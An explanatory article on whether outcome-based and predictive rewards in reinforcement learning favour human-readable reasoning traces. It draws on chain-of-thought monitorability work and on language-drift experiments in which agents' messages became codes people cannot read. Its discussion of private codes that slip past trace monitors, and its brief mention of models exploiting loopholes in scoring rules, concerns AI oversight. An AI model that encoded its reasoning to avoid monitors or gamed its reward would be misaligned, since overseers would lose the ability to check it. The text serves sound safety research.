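# Why Reward on Answers or Predictions Does Not Directly Favour Readable Reasoning

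## What a reasoning trace is and what the reward can see

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, a rationale, or the model's thoughts. Writing out their reasoning helps models solve hard problems, so developers train them to do it, largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and an update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Often the rule grades only the final answer. This is the basis of an important argument in AI safety, that such training does not directly favour traces a person can read.

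The readers of a trace include monitors, which are automated systems that flag signs that a model intends to misbehave, so that someone can block or review the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls such monitoring a unique opportunity for safety and warns that it may be fragile. Traces also help developers notice when a test of a model has gone wrong for an uninteresting reason, such as a bug in the test.

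### From prompt to trace to answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the text so far. To generate text, the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. For example, the prompt x might be "Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many are left?" The model first generates a trace z and then an answer y, whose probability depends on both the prompt and the trace. The probability of the whole output is therefore p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), the chance of writing that trace times the chance of giving that answer after it.

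Because the draw is random, the same prompt yields different traces on different tries. Here are three possible ones:

- **Plain English:** "Three boxes of 12 make 36 pencils. Taking away 7 leaves 29."
- **Shorthand:** "3×12=36, −7, 29."
- **Private code:** "Tallow tallow owl, gate under marrow."

The last of these would be useless to almost any model. But suppose that, during training, a model has come to use "tallow tallow owl" where a person would write 36, and that it answers 29 after the coded trace as reliably as after the English one. Nothing in how language models work rules this out. In a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, any sufficiently long chain of step-by-step computation has to pass through the trace, which serves as scratch memory. Korbak and colleagues emphasise this because it means that on hard enough problems the trace must contain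 something the model uses. They also concede that it doesn't guarantee anyone can understand the trace, because the tokens could in principle carry quite different meanings from their usual ones.

### What the reward depends on

An *outcome reward* is a training score that depends only on the final answer: 1 if the model answers 29, say, and 0 if it answers anything else. Where a program can check answers automatically, as with sums, or with code that has to pass tests, people call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The expected outcome reward on a question is the average score across all the traces the model might write:

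expected reward = sum over all traces z of p(z | x) × p(correct y | x, z)

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) starts a formal proof about drift from this quantity. A trace affects the sum only through how often the model writes it and how often the correct answer follows. The sum doesn't measure whether a person could read the trace, so two traces that lead to 29 equally often score the same, whether the model wrote them in plain English, shorthand or private code.

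Suppose the model writes the English trace 60% of the time, the shorthand 30% and the code 10%, and that each leads to the right answer 80% of the time. The expected reward is 0.48 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.80. If the model instead writes English 10% of the time and code 60%, the expected reward is 0.08 + 0.24 + 0.48, which is still 0.80, even though a human reader would see a drastic change in the traces.

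(The success rate belongs to a trace and a model together. The coded trace is worth 0.8 only for a model that has learned the code; hand it to a different model and it is probably worth nothing.)

A *predictive reward* works without an answer key. It scores a trace by how much the trace raises the probability that the model gives to some known text that follows. Suppose a textbook prints the pencil question and continues "Mia has 29 pencils left." The model gives that continuation a probability of 0.2 without a trace and 0.8 after the English trace. The reward is based on this rise, and equals 0.6 if the designer uses the plain difference or about 1.39 if the designer uses the natural logarithm of the ratio. A coded trace that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gets the same reward. Even when the predicted text is good English, the reward doesn't directly favour good English in the trace,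 because it depends only on how the trace changes the model's predictions.

### How the score reaches the words of the trace

So far this section has covered the score. Training must also turn the score into changes in the model, which raises the question of whether readability has an effect at that stage.

A *rollout* is one sampled trace together with its answer, used as a unit of training data. A *policy gradient* is an update that raises the probability of a rollout when its reward exceeds a baseline and lowers it when the reward falls short, in proportion to the difference. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model, which selects tokens as its actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the update into two factors. The first is a direction of change in the model's parameters that would make a given token more likely. The second is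 a number for how good the outcome was, which determines whether the update moves along that direction or against it, and how far.

One common baseline is the average reward over several rollouts for the same prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five responses to one maths question, three correct and two wrong, so the baseline is 0.6. Each correct response has an *advantage* (reward minus baseline) of +0.4, and each wrong one has −0.6. Suppose these are rollouts for the pencil question. Of the three correct traces, one is in English, one in shorthand and one in code. The two wrong traces are in clear English but contain the line "three boxes of 12 make 38". The update pushes the coded rollout up by the same +0.4 as the other correct ones, and pushes the two wrong rollouts down for their bad arithmetic, even though their traces are readable.

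The method also treats every part of a rollout alike, whether or not it is useful or readable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a widely used algorithm of this family called GRPO, divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group and assigns the result to every token of the output. A garbled phrase in the middle of a successful trace is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Some other algorithms train a second network to estimate the eventual reward at each token, so they do treat tokens differently. But these differences still don't depend on whether a person can read the tokens, because the network estimates only reward.

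The length of a trace does affect training. The *DeepSeekMath* objective averages over the tokens in each output, so it reinforces each token of a short correct output more strongly than each token of a long one. But it still treats a shorthand and a code of equal length the same way.

In supervised training on human-written traces, by contrast, the developer supplies the trace as well as the answer. The loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) is the sum of a penalty for each token, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the human writer used. If the writer put "boxes" and the model gave "boxes" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. If the model has shifted towards "tallow" and gives "boxes" only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6, even if the model goes on to answer 29. *DeepSeekMath* writes both kinds of training as one formula, a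 sum over tokens with a coefficient on each, which is always 1 in supervised training. The source of the tokens is probably the more important difference here. People choose them in supervised training, while in reinforcement learning the model generates them and the reward only determines which are kept.

Supervised training favours readable traces only because the traces in the dataset are readable. If those traces were written in a private code, the same loss would favour that code just as strongly.

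Many training objectives include *KL divergence* alongside the reward. It measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the first set, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability in the first set and its probability in the second, and it is zero if the two sets are identical. When the model in the earlier example went from 60/30/10 to 10/30/60 over English, shorthand and code, its KL divergence from where it started was about 0.90, with no change in expected reward. A *KL penalty* subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a strength usually written beta, from what training tries to maximize. This penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, normally an earlier version of itself. If the reference model writes English, the penalty discourages moving to code. But it doesn't test readability, because it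 penalizes any wording to which the reference model gives a low probability, including wording that a reader would find clearer.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The sum above shows only that the reward does not favour readability. People tend to confuse this with two other claims, that the reward favours unreadability and that training will produce unreadable traces.

The reward would favour unreadable traces only if they reached the right answer more often. If the code in the invented example leads to 29 in 9 cases out of 10, while English and shorthand still do so in 8, then swapping English for code raises the expected reward from 0.81 to 0.86, and training would favour the swap. If the code leads to 29 only half the time, the same swap lowers the expected reward from 0.77 to 0.62. Which of these cases resembles real models is an empirical question.

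Predicting that training *will* produce unreadable traces also requires knowing where the model starts, what it happens to sample, and how far the updates move it. A reward that scores two ways of writing equally does not push a model that starts out writing English to stop. Sullivan and Koller, whose theorem is among the strongest versions of the indifference argument, write that RLVR provides a setting in which drift can arise but does not by itself cause it. Korbak and colleagues say only that outcome-based training "might no longer incentivise legibility".

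Outcome and predictive rewards may favour readable traces indirectly. Models learned arithmetic from people who wrote it out in words, so a model that writes "three boxes of 12 make 36" may well be more likely to get to 29 than one that writes nonsense. *Direct pressure* on readability means a term in the training objective that changes when readability changes and everything else stays fixed, including the chance of a correct answer. Outcome and predictive rewards contain no such term. If training favours English traces because they work better, the pressure towards English is indirect and lasts only as long as English keeps working better for that model.

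The trace can come under indirect pressure in other ways. The same parameters typically produce both the trace and the answer, so training the answer to please human raters may change how the trace reads. Raters who see the trace may be influenced by it when they judge the answer. And if developers read traces to find and patch loopholes in their scoring rules, they exert a sort of selection on traces from one training run to the next. All three examples come from Korbak and colleagues, and none of them clearly favours readable traces over traces that look agreeable or reveal less.

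Developers can grade the trace itself, which researchers call process supervision. This puts direct pressure on readability if the grader rewards clear prose, but not if it only penalizes length, since a length penalty treats a terse English sentence and an equally terse string of code alike. *CLORE* (2026), a paper on making traces more efficient, argues that methods that regulate length penalize illegible content only weakly and may reinforce it.

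### Readable, faithful, and useful to a monitor

*Readability* means that a competent human reader can follow the trace in the ordinary meaning of its words. Much of the literature uses the word "legibility", but not always in the same sense. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, note that some researchers ask whether a person can follow the trace, others whether an AI judge finds meaningless text in it, and others whether a weaker model can use it to catch bad answers. They measure whether a weaker model can finish the problem when given part of the trace. A weaker model might do this with text that no person could read, so results under one definition may not hold under another.

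Even a definition that involves a human reader requires choices. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4 and gives a 0 to a trace wholly in a different language from the prompt, because the person who asked the question should be able to follow it. A clear Chinese trace for an English question therefore scores 0, although any Chinese speaker could read it. But a trace that is muddled or takes a wrong path can still score 4 if a person can follow it.

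*Faithfulness*, meaning whether the trace reflects what produced the answer, is separate from readability. A model might settle on 29 before it writes a word and then write a tidy derivation that played no part in the answer, which makes the trace readable but unfaithful. The "tallow" trace is unreadable, but it may reflect the computation well if the model really depends on it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, draw a closely related distinction between traces that an outsider can check but that don't affect the answer, and traces that affect the answer but are too vague or incomplete to check. The outcome reward doesn't directly test faithfulness or readability, but either can fail without the other, so evidence that a trace is unfaithful is of little use in judging whether its language has drifted.

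To catch misbehaviour from a trace, a monitor needs the trace to contain whatever would reveal it, in a form the monitor can use. A readable trace may still leave out the step that matters. Emmons and colleagues use the term coverage for whether a trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output, and they score it separately from readability. A trace in a language the user can't read may still get full marks for coverage if a translator would find every step present. Human readability isn't strictly required for monitoring either, since an AI monitor might follow text that people cannot. Emmons and colleagues therefore treat what a human can monitor as a lower bound on what some monitor could.

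## 2017–2021: Agents rewarded only for task success change their language

Researchers ran into this problem years before today's reasoning models, in small neural networks that sent each other messages. They usually trained two networks on human text, then tuned them on a score for a joint task that ignored how the messages were worded. Often the messages stopped being recognisable English. Researchers call this *language drift*, which means that a model's wording, grammar or word meanings move away from ordinary human language during training. The message in these experiments is roughly like a trace, since one network writes it, another reads it, and the reward depends only on the final result.

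In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to haggle over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against another agent with their points as the reward. When both agents kept learning, they diverged from human language, so Lewis and colleagues froze the partner and added one round of imitation after every four reinforcement updates. This mostly prevented the divergence while still improving the agent's score. The tuned agent beat the imitation-only agent by 7.1 points to 4.2, and its perplexity on human messages (roughly, how poorly it predicts text that people wrote) rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Some of that rise may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

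Agents that start with no English don't invent anything like it. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues showed one agent an object with a colour, a shape and a style, and had a second agent find out two of these attributes by exchanging symbols with the first. The agents earned near-perfect rewards in training under every set-up. But when they had 64 symbols each, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of symbols to identify whole objects, so the agents succeeded on only 25.6% of objects they hadn't seen in training. Smaller vocabularies of 3 and 12 symbols still produced a code that was very hard to interpret. The agents gave each symbol a consistent meaning for each kind of question only after Kottur and colleagues limited the answering agent to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds.

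So task reward alone is a poor way to get a human-like language. But language models start with one, so for them it matters more whether training on the reward moves them away from it.

### A translation game with English in the middle

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game that makes changes in the agents' language easy to measure. A writer network reads a French sentence and produces a message in English. A reader network sees only the message and translates it into German. Both start as ordinary translation models trained on TED talks, then train together on captions of photographs. The writer's reward is the log-probability that the reader gives to the correct German caption after reading the message, so it is effectively a predictive reward. The reader learns at the same time, by supervised training on the German captions. Lee and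 colleagues used human-written English captions of the same photographs only to check how good the English still was.

They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's words and short phrases overlap with a human-written reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training on the captions | English message | German output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
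| Reader only, writer frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus image score | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, plus language-model score | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, plus both scores | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Tuning both networks on the task reward raised the German score by about 8 points and lowered the English score by about 15. Most of the improvement in German didn't require the English to change, because tuning the reader alone raised the German score to 22.37. Tuning the writer too added another 2 points to the German score and cut the English score by more than half.

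The tuned writer turned the caption "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table" into "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by the word "table" five more times. The reader still produced a good German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. In another run, the writer used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions that mentioned a child, and in the examples Lee and colleagues print, the reader translated it with the German for "child". No training sentence linked the two words, so the networks must have learned this meaning during tuning.

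(The scores probably understate the drift. Left alone, the writer kept repeating tokens, since it had no explicit incentive to stop, so Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of the French sentence.)

Their first remedy rewarded fluency directly, by adding to the writer's reward the log-probability of the message under a separate language model trained on English. This raised the English score from 12.38 to 21.63 when the language model was trained on Wikipedia articles, and to about 25 when it was trained on photo captions. But the added term depends only on the message, so it doesn't measure whether the message means the same as the French sentence. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the intended message is about two elephants and a lion, but a sentence about democracy being a political system would still pass as good English. Swaps like "punk" for "child" still occurred,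 though less often.

The second remedy, visual grounding, added a score from a model that matches captions to photographs, so a message received a higher reward if it fitted the picture. On its own, this did little for the English, but combined with the language-model score it improved the content words. Where the human translation contained a given verb, the writer trained on task reward alone produced that verb 17% of the time. Adding the language-model score raised this to 18%, and adding the image score as well raised it to 26%. For adjectives, the language-model score lowered the figure from 32% to 21%, and the image score raised it to 33%. Lee and colleagues saw no swaps of the "punk" kind once both scores were in place. With a language model trained on photo captions, the English score reached 26.24, close to its starting value.

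Ranking these systems by fluency alone would have put them in the wrong order. The writer with only the language-model score produced messages that were slightly more probable as English than those from the writer with both scores, but further from what a human translator wrote.

The German scores improved as the English recovered, so something close to English was a better code for this task than the one produced by training on task reward alone. Training probably drifted into a code that worked well enough, rather than finding one more efficient than English, and the reward did not reliably lead back to English. The training objective also included a bonus for varied word choice, meant to encourage exploration, which may have contributed to the drift.

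### Structural drift, semantic drift and a remedy

The two remedies repaired different kinds of damage, which *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) calls *structural drift*, a loss of fluency and grammar, and *semantic drift*, a loss of fit between a message's literal meaning and what it is about. For example, "a punk sitting on a rock" is fluent and grammatical, but it clearly shows semantic drift if the picture is of a small child.

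In their game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. They measured structural drift by the message's log-probability under an ordinary language model, and semantic drift by its log-probability under a model also given the target picture. Before any reward training, a captioning model scored −8.63 on the first measure and −7.72 on the second (closer to zero is better). Tuning it only on the listener's success lowered the scores to −442.00 and −279.55, and a typical message began "it is camping camping" and continued in the same way. A KL penalty for diverging from the captioning model kept the scores at −11.75 and −10.78.

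Both measures fall sharply together here because a string of repeated words is improbable whether or not the model is given the picture. A different speaker shows semantic drift more clearly. It could only choose among 20 captions sampled from a frozen captioning model, so its grammar stayed mostly intact, but it still came to use "tree" for the ground.

Lazaridou and colleagues also found a subtler problem, which they call pragmatic drift, in which the speaker and listener agree on an interpretation that a person wouldn't share. They restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, human listeners picked the right picture 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When training also adjusted how both networks processed images, the trained listener's accuracy rose to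 96% and human listeners' accuracy fell to 88%. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the trained listener still chose correctly. The effect is small, but a person reading that message would understand every word and miss whatever information the listener was using.

Images and extra language models aren't always available, so Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, looked for a remedy that needs neither. Their method repeats a short cycle:

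- Copy the current writer and reader, and tune the copies on the task for a while (4,000 steps in the translation game).
- Have the tuned writer, called the teacher, produce messages for the training sentences.
- Train the original writer, the student, to imitate those messages, but only for 200 steps.
- Let the student's reader adjust to the new messages, and start again from the student.

The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. A learner who has only limited exposure to a language tends to pick up its regular patterns and miss its oddities. The short imitation phase is supposed to work the same way, so that the student learns the teacher's better translations but not its oddities. In most cycles, the student's messages were more probable as English than the teacher's.

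In the same French–English–German game, Lu and colleagues started with scores of 15.68 for German and 29.39 for English. Unconstrained tuning raised the German score to 27.11 but lowered the English score to 14.5. Seeded iterated learning raised German to 28.29 and kept English at 29.40. Lu and colleagues trained the writer by passing the reader's error signal back into it, whereas Lee and colleagues used policy gradients, so the drift isn't specific to policy gradients.

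The method has to keep running, however. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued training with the task reward alone, the English score fell sharply while the German kept improving. The earlier cycles had evidently not made the writer's English good enough to last without the method. The method also works poorly with rare words. For example, a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall became "a man that the datawall of the datad".

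An alternative to seeded iterated learning is to mix human translations into the training, much as Lewis and colleagues did with human negotiations. Lu, Singhal and colleagues tested this in a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020). It preserved the English for about 150,000 steps and then failed suddenly. Giving the human data more weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and also lowered the task score. Around the time of the collapse, the gradient for improving the task and the gradient for fitting the human data began to point in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but it left the writer worse at predicting what human translators write. Combining the two methods avoided the collapse and recovered some of that loss.

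### Two conventions that earn the same reward

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) explains why training ends in one code and not another, for a game small enough to solve exactly. An instructor sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends either "push red" or "push blue". An executor sees only the message and pushes a button. The reward is 1 if the executor pushes red after a triangle or blue after a square, and 0 otherwise, whatever the message was.

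Under the English convention, the instructor sends "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square, and the executor does as the message says. Let i be the probability that the instructor follows this convention and e the probability that the executor does. The executor pushes the right button if both agents follow English, and also if both reverse it. So

expected reward = i × e + (1 − i) × (1 − e)

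The reward is 1 if i and e are both 1. It is also 1 if both are 0, in which case "push red" means push blue.

To see which convention training reaches, follow the gradient. A small increase in i changes the reward at a rate of 2e − 1, and a small increase in e changes it at a rate of 2i − 1. Each agent therefore moves towards whichever convention its partner currently favours, and moves faster the more strongly the partner favours it. Now write a for i − ½ and b for e − ½, the distances from an even split. If training follows the gradient in very small steps (a *gradient flow*), a changes at the rate 2b and b at the rate 2a. Adding and subtracting these gives

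rate of change of (a + b) = 2(a + b)

rate of change of (a − b) = −2(a − b)

The difference between the agents shrinks towards zero, while the sum i + e moves exponentially away from 1. If the sum starts above 1, both probabilities end at 1 and the pair uses English. If it starts below 1, both end at 0 and the pair uses the reverse.

If an executor that understands English fairly well (e = 0.7) trains with an instructor at i = 0.2, the sum is 0.9. The instructor sends the wrong message 80% of the time, so an executor that obeys English usually pushes the wrong button, and training lowers e faster than it raises i. When e reaches 0.5, i has risen only to about 0.28. From then on, each agent makes the other less likely to follow English, and they finish in the reversed convention. The expected reward rises from 0.38 to 1, so anyone watching only the score would think that training had gone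 perfectly.

If the same executor, which starts at 0.7, is paired with an instructor that starts at 0.4, the sum is 1.1. The executor falls to about 0.67 while the instructor rises to 0.5, and then both rise to 1. The reward again ends at 1, but this time "push red" has its ordinary meaning.

An instructor at 0.2 does worse at English than chance, and two agents that both begin above 0.5 never drift in this game. The result is therefore more reassuring for well-trained models than it first appears. But real vocabularies have thousands of words, and small networks may have learned the rarer ones only weakly, so "punk" could plausibly have started close to the 0.5 threshold.

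Jacob and colleagues propose to fix this by giving the executor more than one task. Suppose a second task reverses the rewards, so that the triangle now calls for blue and the square for red. Each task has its own instructor, but they share one executor. Suppose also that the executor starts at 0.7 again, and that both instructors send "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square only 20% of the time. In the original task, these messages pull the executor towards reversed English, as before. In the second task, the same messages match English 80% of the time, because the triangle now calls for "push blue", so they pull the executor towards English with equal force. The two pulls cancel, and the executor at first stays at 0.7.

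Meanwhile, each instructor adapts to an executor that mostly obeys English, so the first starts to send "push red" for the triangle more often and the second less often. Once the instructors differ, their net effect is to raise the executor's probability of obeying English, which climbs to 1. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens for any executor that starts above 0.5, whatever starting value the two instructors share.

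The reversed convention would still earn full reward on both tasks, so the reward still favours neither convention. Sharing the executor changes only which of the two equally good solutions training finds. The exact cancellation requires the two tasks to be mirror images and the instructors to start out identical, and real tasks are unlikely to meet these conditions.

Jacob and colleagues also tested agents in a more complex setting, the strategy game MiniRTS, where an instructor issues written commands and an executor moves the units. Both first learned from 5,392 games in which pairs of people played rule-based opponents, and then trained on whether they won or lost. The instructor could only choose among the 500 commands that people had used most often, so any drift had to be in what the commands meant, not in their grammar. One executor trained under a single set of rules, and another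 trained with three instructors, each under a different set.

Sharing an executor reduced drift in MiniRTS but did not remove it. Jacob and colleagues tested what the executors did when told to build a particular unit. Summed over the kinds of unit, the probabilities of building something else were 2.98 for the single-rules executor and 1.98 for the shared one. They also paired each executor with an instructor that had learned only by imitating people, and so used the commands in their human sense. The shared executor won 60.7% of these games and the single-rules executor 48.4%, but the shared executor had played three times as many games in total. With the same total, the single-rules executor won 59.2%, so much of the gap on this test probably comes from practice. Across this and three similar tests with unfamiliar instructors, the shared executor led by between 1.5 and 4.2 points when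 both had played the same number of games.

In MiniRTS, unlike in the triangle game, some of the drift occurred because the reward favoured a particular change of meaning. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen under the original rules, so an executor that treated an order for swordsmen as an order for spearmen tended to do better.

### From two networks to one

The translation game is the closest match to a reasoning model. Its writer started out in English and its reward was the probability of correct human text, but its messages still drifted away from English. A reasoning trace can also drift structurally, by decaying into fragments, or semantically, by keeping its grammar while some of its words take on new meanings. Checking that a trace looks like normal English would catch only the structural drift.

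But a reasoning model writes and reads its trace with the same weights, whereas the writer and reader in most of these games were separate networks that could cause each other to drift. The simplest way to represent shared weights in the triangle game is to set i equal to e. The expected reward becomes i² + (1 − i)², which increases with i whenever i is above 0.5. Training then pushes a model that starts above 0.5 further towards English, so the drift in the worked example can't happen.

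This is a decent argument for optimism, but it assumes that a network's habits as a writer and as a reader move together. A large network could change what it writes in one kind of context while reading the same word normally everywhere else. The negotiation agents of Lewis and colleagues already used one set of parameters for reading and writing, and they still diverged from human language when both partners learned. (There were still two of them, so each was adapting to the other's changes.)

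Learning from human text also doesn't stop a reader from giving words new meanings. The German translator and the MiniRTS executor both started that way, but their interpretations shifted once training could change them. The reader in the negotiation experiments kept its original meanings because Lewis and colleagues froze it. In ordinary RLVR, the reader keeps changing along with the writer.

A modern language model has learned English much more thoroughly than a small translation network trained on TED talks, and it uses the same words across a huge range of tasks. The reasoning of Jacob and colleagues suggests that this variety should help keep the meanings of words stable. However, their proof doesn't cover language models, because it gives each task its own instructor, while a language model is both the writer and the reader in every task.

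The reader of a trace also has more information than the German translator had. The translator never saw the French sentence, so the writer lost reward when the translator couldn't decode its message. A reasoning model can still read the prompt when it answers. On questions easy enough to answer from the prompt alone, its trace could turn into gibberish without lowering the reward.

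## 2022–2024: Rationales rewarded for predicting the right answer or the next words

In 2022 researchers began to train a single language model on traces it had written itself, so the same network both wrote and read them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) kept the traces that ended in the right answer and trained the model on those. Two years later some of the same researchers extended the idea to ordinary web text, rewarding traces that made the next words easier to predict. The traces they printed are mostly readable, but the reward can't be the reason, because it has no term for wording.

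### Keeping the rationales that reach the right answer

Questions with known answers are plentiful, while worked solutions written by people are scarce and expensive. STaR (short for Self-Taught Reasoner) gets round this by having the model write the solutions, which the paper calls rationales. The procedure is a loop:

- Put about ten worked examples in the prompt, so that the model copies their format.
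- Have the model write a rationale and an answer for each training question.
- Where the answer is wrong, give the model the correct answer as a hint and have it write a new rationale.
- Keep every rationale that led to the correct answer, and delete the hints from the prompts.
- Fine-tune the original pretrained model on what remains, use the result to write the next batch, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

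The pseudocode confirms that every round starts again from the original model, which Zelikman and colleagues say they did to avoid overfitting. Because the altered weights are thrown away, drift in the model's language can pass to the next round only through the text of the kept rationales. Much as in seeded iterated learning, an odd use of a word would have to appear in those rationales often enough for a fresh copy of the model to learn it.

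But the protection weakens in later rounds, because each round trains for 20% more steps than the one before. On school maths problems, training grew from 40 steps in the first round to 7,912 in the thirtieth. Several later methods also dropped the restart. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists four descendants of STaR that keep training the latest model instead of retraining from the base model each time.

Keeping the successes and discarding the rest looks like a way to build a dataset, but it is also a policy gradient. With an outcome reward, the gradient of the expected reward on a question is

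average over sampled rollouts of [reward × gradient of log p(rationale and answer | question)]

Each example's gradient is multiplied by 0 if the answer is wrong, which amounts to deleting the example, and by 1 if the answer is right, which amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on it. STaR only approximates this gradient because it takes many steps on each batch and mostly uses the most likely continuation for each question instead of a random sample.

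The wording of a rationale therefore has no effect on whether it survives, and the quality of its reasoning matters only through its effect on the answer. One of the tests was CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing is right 20% of the time. Some of the surviving rationales were readable but did not explain why the answer was correct. They consisted only of the claims that the answer must have a certain property, that one option had it, and that this option was therefore correct.

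The loop worked well for its time. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, got 36.6% on CommonsenseQA when prompted with worked examples, 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, and 72.5% after STaR. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, got 73.0%. Zelikman and colleagues describe the rationales as generally coherent and similar in structure to the examples in the prompt. They also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales by how well they justified the answer. The workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationales above those from the model before STaR training than the reverse. This tests persuasiveness more than readability, but garbled text would presumably have ranked low.

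Two observations late in the paper are more relevant to drift. When Zelikman and colleagues left the worked examples out of the prompt in later rounds, the rationales grew less and less like the original ones. They put the word "drift" in quotation marks, and recommend keeping the examples where a consistent style matters, "which may benefit explainability". With the hints in use, they found that leaving the examples out after the first round made no substantial difference to final performance. So the style could move quite a long way at little cost in score. (Including the examples during fine-tuning did help somewhat, raising accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 69.9% to 72.5%.)

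Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at higher temperatures, which make the model's choices more random, to solve more of the training questions. More of the correct answers then came from incorrect reasoning, and the filter kept those too. On arithmetic, where the rationales are columns of digits and carries, the model's working "diverge[d] into meaninglessness" and its accuracy stagnated. Outcome-filtered training clearly produced unreadable traces here, but the model had not found a better private code. The meaningless working was worse for the task, and training failed to correct it because lucky answers kept passing the filter.

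### A thought after every token

STaR needs questions with answers. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to learn reasoning from any text. They argued that most writing leaves out steps. A proof skips lines, for example, and a reader who fills them in can better predict what comes next. They continued training Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages.

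Suppose a page contains the sentence "Mia packed 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gave away 7, which left her with 29 pencils." After every token of the page, the model writes a short trace, which Zelikman and colleagues call a thought. In their runs, each thought is 8, 12 or 16 tokens long and sits between a learned start marker and a learned end marker. Both markers start out with the internal representation of an em dash, because writers often use a dash where they pause to think. No thought depends on the thoughts at other places in the page, so the model can write them all in parallel.

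The model then predicts the next words in the text, once with the thought and once without. A small extra network called the *mixing head* combines the two predictions. It takes the model's internal states from both cases and outputs a weight that sets how much the final prediction relies on the thought. Without it, thoughts would make predictions worse at the start of training, because a pretrained model has not been trained on text with thoughts inserted after every token.

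Finally, training scores the thoughts. The model writes several at each position, and the reward for a thought T is

reward(T) = log p(true next words | text so far, T) − average of the same quantity over all thoughts at that position

The probability here is the mixed one, and the "next words" are usually several tokens, so that a thought can earn reward for getting the sense of what follows without pinning down the very next token. The update uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method:

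update = reward(T) × gradient of log p(T | text so far)

Zelikman and colleagues made training steadier by dropping thoughts with negative rewards, so below-average thoughts had no effect on the reward-based update. They also kept an ordinary training loss that raises the probability of the true text.

### Why the wording drops out

Suppose the model has reached "which left her with" and writes three thoughts. One is "36 take away 7", one is "tallow tallow owl", and one is "pencils come in boxes". The true continuation, "29 pencils", has a probability of 0.8 after each of the first two and 0.2 after the last. The natural logarithms are −0.22, −0.22 and −1.61, with an average of −0.69. The rewards come to

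- "36 take away 7": +0.46
- "tallow tallow owl": +0.46
- "pencils come in boxes": −0.92, which training ignores

The update then adds 0.46 times the gradient of log p("36 take away 7") to 0.46 times the gradient of log p("tallow tallow owl"). The readable thought and the coded one get the same multiplier, while the remaining thought, a fluent English sentence, contributes nothing. If all three thoughts had led to 0.8, every reward would have been zero and the update would not have favoured any of them.

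As with the outcome reward, the objective as a whole favours neither the English thought nor the coded one. For a fixed reader, moving probability from one to the other leaves the expected score unchanged, so the slope of the objective in that direction is exactly zero. A single number multiplies the gradient of the whole thought's log-probability, so no individual word gets a bonus or penalty for being ordinary.

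Wording does affect the update through p(T), the model's probability of writing the thought. A thought the model rarely writes is rarely reinforced, so of two equally rewarded thoughts, the one it already writes more often tends to be reinforced more. But p(T) reflects what the model learned earlier, and it would favour code in the same way if the model had started out writing in code.

### What the thoughts looked like

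Without any training on the test tasks, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. The model answered without writing out a solution, so these scores are low by the standards of models that reason at length. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Training on general web pages raised accuracy less, to 8.1% on GSM8K and 42.6% on CommonsenseQA.

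Most tokens were about as easy to predict with a thought as without one. The improvement came from a small share of difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of a new step in a proof. At most positions, therefore, the reward put little constraint on what the thought said.

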